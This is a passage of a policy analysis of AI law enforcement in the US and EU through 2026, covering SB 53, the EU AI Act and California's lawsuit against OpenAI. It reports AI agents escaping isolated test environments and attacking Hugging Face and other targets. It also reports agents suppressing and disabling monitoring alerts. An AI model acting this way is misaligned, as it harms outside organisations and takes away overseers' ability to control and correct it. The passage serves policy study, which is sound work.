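Some states kept legislating under the same pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois added mandatory audits in July 2026. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, because it would create "a fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed it anyway. Polis, also a Democrat, faced similar arguments about a patchwork of laws at about the same time and acted on them, replacing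 Colorado's Act a week after the letter to Lamont.

Resistance has also come from both parties. In May 2025, 40 Republican and Democratic attorneys general opposed the moratorium in a letter to Congress organised through the National Association of Attorneys General. The moratorium would have reduced their own powers, so a Republican attorney general could oppose it without wanting strict AI laws. Signing a letter to protect an enforcement power also does not show a willingness to use it. But the letter does suggest that even Republicans could oppose the administration on this question with tolerable political consequences.

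### The White House accord and the FTC's probe

On 29 September 2026 the administration offered a voluntary alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is not legally enforceable.

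The accord and a framework-adherence law both rest on a company's own promises. Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty if the company breaks them, whereas under the accord a company that never hires its auditor faces only embarrassment. Ordinary consumer law may narrow this difference. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls, the FTC or a state attorney general might treat the statement as deceptive. No enforcer is known to have tried this with the accord. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws such as consumer protection statutes in place.

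The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In July, the FTC had proposed overriding state laws that burdened these companies. The administration had also told the agency to drop theories of liability that unduly burdened AI, and since June the president has been able to remove its commissioners at will. The investigation suggests that race rhetoric does not always deter enforcers, even at an agency that should have been among the easiest to deter.

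An investigation has few political consequences until it leads to a complaint, however, and the FTC could close this one without explanation. A federal investigation is also compatible with weaker state enforcement, because the administration has argued about who should regulate developers as well as how strictly. Officials who want a single national regulator have a reason to show that the federal government is already acting.

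### The elections of November 2026

The midterm elections made a federal override less likely. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats gained a net six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

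From January, Democrats can block any bill that would override state AI laws. They can't easily pass their own version, floor preemption, because it needs either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support to override a veto. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A deadlock would leave SB 53, the executive order and the Justice Department's power to sue in place. Democrats are also divided over how to organise their work on AI. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

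In the threshold test, a lower risk of override makes the largest proportional difference in weak cases. With the earlier illustrative numbers, an enforcer with a vague rule and a one-in-four risk of override could bear a political loss of only 1. If that risk fell to one in twenty, the expected benefit would rise from 3 to 3.8, and the loss the enforcer could bear would rise by 80%, to 1.8. Under a clear rule, the same change would raise the bearable loss by 40%, from 4 to 5.6.

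The change comes too late to explain how enforcers behaved for most of 2026, but it offers a way to test whether the threat of preemption was holding attorneys general back. If it was, they should open more cases in 2027 under laws that have not changed. However, a rise in cases could also be a response to the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

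## European simplification and the Commission's AI enforcement powers, 2024 to 2026

American states and the federal government are still arguing over who should police AI developers. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the sole enforcer for the most capable models. The Commission also proposes the EU's laws, promotes its competitiveness and negotiates its trade deals, including those with Washington. The officials who worry about trade and growth therefore work for the same institution as the enforcers, whereas ministers had to press the FSA from outside.

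### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products, began on 2 August 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a provider must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

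Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

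The Act states the systemic-risk duties as principles and doesn't list the tests a provider must run or the level of risk at which it must stop. Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

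Under that chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework that states which levels of risk it will not accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. It sends the framework, and later a report on each new model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. Signatories need to publish summaries of these documents only where this helps reduce systemic risk, so outsiders will often know less about the promises a company makes in Europe than about those it makes in California.

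The Code resembles a framework-adherence law but binds companies less directly. If a signatory breaks its own framework, the Commission would have to show that the lapse also breached the Act. In the threshold test, this extra step lowers the Commission's chance of winning. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them formally.

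The arrangement also helps the enforcer, because the duty to assess and reduce risk comes from the Act. A company can't escape that duty by deleting a promise from its framework the day before a release, and the duty applies to Meta even though it hasn't signed anything.

### The fines and the sole enforcer

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported the next day, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, that the Commission can now test models itself and restrict access to them. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and grounds for a fine include ignoring a request for information as well as breaking the Act's other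 rules.

The two limits on fines, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. But providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission must check a model's release date before it can build a case.

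Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* explains that the Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. This prevents 27 national authorities from interpreting the same duty differently. It also means that if the Commission hesitates, nobody else can step in as New York's attorney general tried to do with national banks.

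The amended Act contains a partial remedy that has no equivalent in SB 53. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach involving an AI system that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also built the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. But the remedy covers only AI systems, not the duties attached to the models themselves, where the safety framework matters.

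### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission gained these powers in the middle of a campaign to reduce regulation. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because of technology, and named its complex digital rules as one of the causes. The Commission responded in January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, which aimed to cut the administrative burden on companies by at least 25%, and on small and medium-sized ones by at least 35%.

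The Commission proposed the AI liability directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. On 11 February 2025, the day JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris summit, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the lighter approach to AI was a response to American pressure and said it came from Europe's own wish to be competitive.

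The date proves little, since the Commission must have prepared the programme before Vance spoke. But the withdrawal removed a private route to enforcement. Injured people can still seek compensation under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, but mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Few victims could use those rules to make a developer follow its safety framework, so enforcement depends more on the Commission.

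In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems, and on 19 November the Commission proposed delaying those rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, as part of simplification, its programme of reducing, delaying or merging regulatory duties.

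Parliament and the member states agreed the final text in June 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July. That was six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
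| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines on general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

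The final text therefore kept the start date for the enforcement powers over general-purpose AI. It changed the dates for high-risk systems but not the provision that had started the general-purpose duties in 2025 or the general start date of 2 August 2026, on which the power to fine depends.

The legislators' stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. This reason did not apply to general-purpose models, for which the Code already existed and the Commission was the only authority needed. The difference in treatment fits the stated reason better than a general wish to please AI companies, which would have gained more from a delay in the 3% fines.

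Competitiveness still influenced the package. The Omnibus cites it as a reason for some of the new standards work, and several changes are unrelated to late standards. For example, companies once had to ensure that staff understood the AI they used, and now need only take measures to support that understanding. Because of the delay, no authority can act against a biased hiring system under the high-risk rules until December 2027.

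The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's powers and gave it sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal offices during an inspection. To force compliance, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. These powers cover AI systems rather than models alone, but a developer that sells its own chatbot provides both.

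The lawmakers also wrote in the preamble that the Commission should give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The preamble guides interpretation but creates no enforceable duty.

### An enforcer that negotiates trade

European commissioners take major decisions collectively, so the trade commissioner helps decide whether to fine an American company, alongside the commissioner who brought the case. An objection from one commissioner to another may leave no public record, whereas a minister who pressures an independent regulator usually does so in a letter or speech.

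Virkkunen has a similar mix of tasks, overseeing both the AI Office's enforcement and the Commission's efforts to spread AI through European industry. The office also does both kinds of work. Its officials reported on enforcement and on their innovation work at a November 2026 meeting of an advisory body on the AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI.

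Concern for European competitiveness would not necessarily make the Commission lenient towards frontier developers, because most of them are American. A fine on OpenAI would cost European developers nothing and might even help Mistral. European companies that use American models could lose if a developer delayed its newest model in the EU or kept it out, as some have done. They could lose more if Washington retaliated against their exports, and most of the pressure has come from that threat.

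American threats grew more specific over 2025. In February Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that burdened American companies. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral.

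The administration also threatened individuals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials involved in what he called the censorship of Americans. On 23 December his department barred five Europeans from the country, including Thierry Breton, who as a commissioner had championed the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Breton had left office in 2024, so the ban could not affect his decisions, but it could show his successors that they might be punished for enforcing the law even after leaving office. In the threshold test, this adds a personal consequence to the political one.

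### The record under the other digital laws

The Commission's other cases against American technology companies are the best test of whether these threats worked. Besides the DSA, the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms treat users and competitors, and the EU's ordinary competition law.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million |
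| 23 April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million |
| 5 September 2025 | Google | Competition law | €2.95 billion |
| 5 December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million in total |

The Commission kept issuing fines throughout the dispute. It fined Apple and Meta two weeks after Trump suspended his highest tariffs for 90 days to allow negotiations. In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, it opened a new investigation of X over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported the latest Google fines and added that in September Google had changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services.

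The 2025 Google case is the best evidence that trade affected a decision. The Commission had planned to announce a fine over Google's advertising business on 1 September. The press reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had objected while the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. The Commission announced the fine on 5 September, and Trump responded the same day by threatening a trade investigation.

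If the reports were accurate, a trade official delayed a competition case for reasons unrelated to competition. The delay lasted only four days, but the reports may have shortened it, since dropping the fine after they appeared would have looked like surrender. This episode does not show how often a commissioner's objection has stopped a case that journalists never heard about.

The size of the fines is another possible sign of restraint. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but Apple's was about 0.15% of its annual revenue, and Meta's was a similar share. The Commission could defend these amounts because the law had applied to both companies for only about a year and the infringements were short. It might have chosen the same amounts without any tariffs.

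The fine against X was also narrower than the original case. The Commission opened the case in December 2023 over several concerns, including illegal content and the manipulation of public debate. The fine two years later covered three easier points: the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The questions about content, which Washington most resented, remained open. The Commission may have feared Washington's reaction, or it may simply have decided to rule first on what it could prove.

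American pressure seems to have changed the timing of one decision, and perhaps the size or scope of others, without stopping enforcement. These cases are a limited guide to AI enforcement because they concern established platforms whose conduct the Commission had investigated for years, whereas the AI Office has had to start from nothing.

### The first four months of AI enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Mätzler, who runs a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office's earlier supervision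 "very cooperative".

The office sent the requests in two sets. In one, it asked leading developers about security, independent testing and how they monitored models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. This larger set concerned the easiest duty to check, because a summary either exists or does not. Press accounts that mention requests to more than 30 companies can make the safety effort seem broader than it was.

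The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but companies probably had to answer them. A simple request is voluntary when the AI Office investigates an AI system, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. These requests concerned models, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model. Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding.

By then, developers' agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and the Commission was building its own secure facilities to test them, according to etailment. By October the Commission had disclosed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the attacks. American officials had cited the global race as a reason to regulate less, but Virkkunen treated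 it as a reason to enforce. She warned that hard global competition could push companies to release products they had not tested enough, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported.

On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act required, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of concealment, though a company that can't track its agents may have trouble showing that it has assessed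 their risks.

Uuk reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had neither opened a formal case nor fined anyone under the general-purpose AI rules.

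The Commission's legal position is uncertain because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. The Commission's best argument is that providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce risks that come from developing them. On that reading, the breach would be the poor risk assessment behind the test rather than the test itself.

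The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements, which gives Anthropic a further defence. Its models reached the internet because an outside testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, so the Commission would have to show that Anthropic should have checked Irregular's work. Losing on either point would leave the Commission with a narrower law, so caution about the first case is reasonable even without pressure from Washington.

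### Patience and deterrence

The Commission's pace under its earlier digital laws helps to judge whether four months of questions is slow.

| Law | Duties or powers began | First formal proceedings | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, largest platforms | August 2023 | December 2023 | December 2025 |
| DMA, largest platforms | March 2024 | March 2024 | April 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | None by early December 2026 | None |

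The AI Office is moving at roughly the pace the Commission kept under the Digital Services Act. It is slower than the Commission was under the Digital Markets Act, when investigators opened cases within three weeks, but those investigators had already studied the same companies for years under competition law. The Commission took more than a year to issue a fine under each of these earlier laws, so the absence of AI fines in December 2026 is almost no evidence of how willing it is to enforce the AI rules.

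Patience also has practical benefits at this stage. The office needs companies to report incidents it could not otherwise discover, and a company that expects a fine for each report may describe its incidents less fully. The office also needs time to build its test facilities, and the rules on how it evaluates models and conducts fine proceedings came into force only on 10 August.

The argument for faster enforcement is that frontier developers release models every few months, so a two-year case would judge a model that few customers still use. A developer also has little reason to spend heavily on compliance if it expects only letters from the Commission. If the Commission set AI fines at the same share of the legal maximum as Apple's, about 1.5%, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would pay about €9 million instead of the maximum of €600 million, and only if the Commission won.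 A developer racing its rivals might accept that cost.

Three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders in an open letter to use all the Act's measures, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers joined them. They also asked the EU to check companies' claims independently, since the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. This second request is more persuasive, because the threat of large fines does little to deter a company if it controls all the evidence of its violations.

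The office can't know in advance which approach will work better, but it has already moved beyond letters, which the FSA preferred over enforcement. It asked general questions in August and specific ones in the autumn, which suggests that it had not given up. By December it was reportedly preparing formal cases.

The reported timing is still consistent with trade having mattered. The Commission planned its proceedings about a month after the midterm elections weakened Trump, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels hoped the result would make a global agreement on AI easier. American investigators were examining the same companies by then, which made it harder to present a European case as an attack on American industry. But the companies' replies had arrived only ten days before Bloomberg's report, which is enough to explain the date without politics.

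## California's first year of enforcement, 2026

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had an allegation from a small watchdog group about one company and one model. The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, began its enforcement with questions to dozens of companies.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework. It also said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

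The rating mattered because OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their promises, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

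OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report clarified that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

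Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that a company that finds its own rules unclear should clarify them before a release. The group later published Gallagher's account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which cites an admission on page 29 of the safety report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher pointed out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

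A representative of Bonta's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It had not publicly acted on the allegation by early December.

The allegation would have made a hard first case. SB 53 would not have excused OpenAI for an honest misreading, but the state would still have had to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading of the framework was correct. If the court preferred OpenAI's reading, the state would have had to prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself could not measure.

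Nobody had been hurt either, which lowers the benefit of winning. In the threshold test, suppose the benefit is 4 instead of 10, the chance of winning is 0.4, and the cost is still 2. The expected benefit is 1.6, less than the cost, so the enforcer doesn't bring the case even if no politician would object. The office's silence is therefore only weak evidence that competitiveness pressure deterred it.

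On the other hand, a ruling that companies bear the risk of their unclear wording would have strengthened later cases under SB 53. An investigation would also have cost much less than a lawsuit. Emails from before the release could have shown whether OpenAI's staff already held the interpretation of the framework that the company later defended. The attorney general's office may have asked for them privately.

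Competitiveness pressure can also weaken a framework before any enforcer reads it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. It was much less detailed than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. On this account, Anthropic could abandon a detailed promise in the voluntary policy without breaching the framework that the law makes binding.

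Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said its original version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But any developer has this incentive when its own finding about a model determines whether it must add costly safeguards, as OpenAI's finding on long-range autonomy did.

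### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on models that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment that should have had no internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

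OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Four days later, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, the safeguards at issue in February. The attack made the Midas Project's complaint look more serious but did not prove it, because it involved later models.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. State officials said the attack fell short of the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 counts a loss of control as reportable only if somebody dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original version.

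A later disclosure came closer to the law's definition of an incident, which includes some deception by models even if nobody is hurt. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

### From letters to a lawsuit

Other states acted publicly before California did. On 4 August, Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, led several states in writing to OpenAI. They accused the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was "in fact, secure and isolated", and added, "It was not" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, also a Republican, joined the letter. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From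 OpenAI*, listed consumer protection and data privacy laws among those that OpenAI may have broken.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, a newsletter item based on a Politico report). He served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 30 September he told a business conference that the matter was "a top priority" and that his office was also looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

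On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits protections while it trains and experiments with models, although it had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It describes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information.

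The complaint cites OpenAI's own report to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that there were 80 attacks on outsiders. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

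The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also focuses on this complaint. By suing, the state can also seek OpenAI's records by asking a judge to order the company to hand over evidence before trial.

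OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He has a point, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. CyberScoop also reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But other companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own precautions. No court had ruled on the state's claims when it filed the lawsuit.

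### Why the state turned to older laws

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither the complaint's introduction nor press accounts of the two claims mention SB 53. But the state's lawyers allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the conduct SB 53 was written to penalise.

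SB 53 could still be part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can rely on a breach of another statute without naming it in the caption. It is not established whether the state has done so here. If it hasn't, comparing the laws suggests why, although these reasons are inferences, not ones Bonta has given.

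| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state would have to prove | OpenAI broke its published framework, failed to file a required document or report, or made a materially false statement | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | OpenAI's conduct endangered many people and the danger outweighed its social value |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | None |
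| Other remedies for the state | None specified | Injunction, return of money, surrender of profits | Order to end the nuisance |

The best-supported reason is the scope of SB 53. State officials had already concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, so OpenAI did not violate the law by not reporting it. The duty to follow a published framework might still have applied, but "internal policies" could include documents that OpenAI never published, and SB 53 does not make those binding.

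The state's current claims may also be easier to prove than a breach of the framework. To prove a breach, the state would have to establish what the framework meant, which was the difficulty in February, and it says OpenAI has withheld the details. To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state can start from the company's own public assurances and reports of what happened. The nuisance claim is riskier because the state is asking a court to apply an old doctrine to software experiments whose worst harms haven't happened.

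The $1 million cap on each SB 53 violation matters less than it seems because the older Unfair Competition Law could allow a higher total. That law's maximum is $2,500 per violation, but a California court may count each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation. For a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for one defendant. The total is less certain, though, because the court could also count violations differently or choose a far smaller penalty.

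The remedies are probably more important to the state. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from practices the state calls unsafe. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53 gives the state no comparable power to dictate a company's precautions.

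The older laws are also harder for the federal government to override, since even the FRONTIER Act would not preempt them. That gives an attorney general worried about preemption a reason to prefer claims under those laws. If that worry influenced Bonta, federal pressure changed which law he used but did not stop the case, and SB 53 lost a chance to be tested in court.

### Suing a company the state depends on

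California had more to lose from this lawsuit than any other state. AI companies brought it $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article gives this as both about 90% of all American venture capital and three times the total for every other state combined. These figures conflict, since a 90% share would be nine times the rest, but the state dominates the industry on either one. About half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn a multibillion-dollar state budget deficit into a surplus.

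Bonta sued one of the two companies anyway, which is the best evidence so far that competitiveness pressure did not stop a state from enforcing the law against a frontier developer. In the complaint, his lawyers also answered the economic argument. They describe California as a global technology hub and accept that AI can increase growth, but only if developers build it safely. Opponents of Britain's competitiveness objective had made much the same argument about sound regulation and the City of London.

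However, the conditions for a lawsuit were unusually favourable. The attack had a victim and worldwide publicity, and OpenAI had admitted the main facts and called the incident a "warning shot". In the threshold test, these factors raise the chance and benefit of winning, and public demand for action lowers the political loss. The February allegation had none of these advantages, so it would have been a better test of Bonta's willingness to enforce SB 53. It produced no visible action in the nine months before the lawsuit.

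Bonta's political position also made the lawsuit easier to bring, because he answers to voters and AI had become an important election issue. The office of attorney general was on the ballot on 3 November. The announcement of the investigation and the subpoena came during the campaign, but he filed the lawsuit 13 days after the election, too late to win votes.

Bonta's earlier dealings with OpenAI were friendlier. In September 2025, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A month later he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, which a non-profit had controlled.

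In return, OpenAI promised to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California, according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In its view, the most important requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security.

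OpenAI's promise to stay in California suggests that Bonta's office cared about keeping a valuable company in the state, which is a competitiveness concern. The promise also weakens the threat to leave that companies usually make against strict enforcement, because OpenAI would have to break an agreement with the attorney general to leave. The agreement had become awkward for Bonta by 2026, when the Economic Security Project published a call from a coalition of campaigners for him to revisit it before OpenAI went public. Because Bonta had relied on OpenAI's safety promises, he had a personal reason to act once OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

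The office had also been preparing to enforce AI laws before the attack. In November 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver et al., 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The office would have had little reason to seek such staff if it expected to ignore the new laws. The complaint lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta, a substantial team for one case, but it doesn't show how many technical investigators the office had hired.

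### Cases in other states

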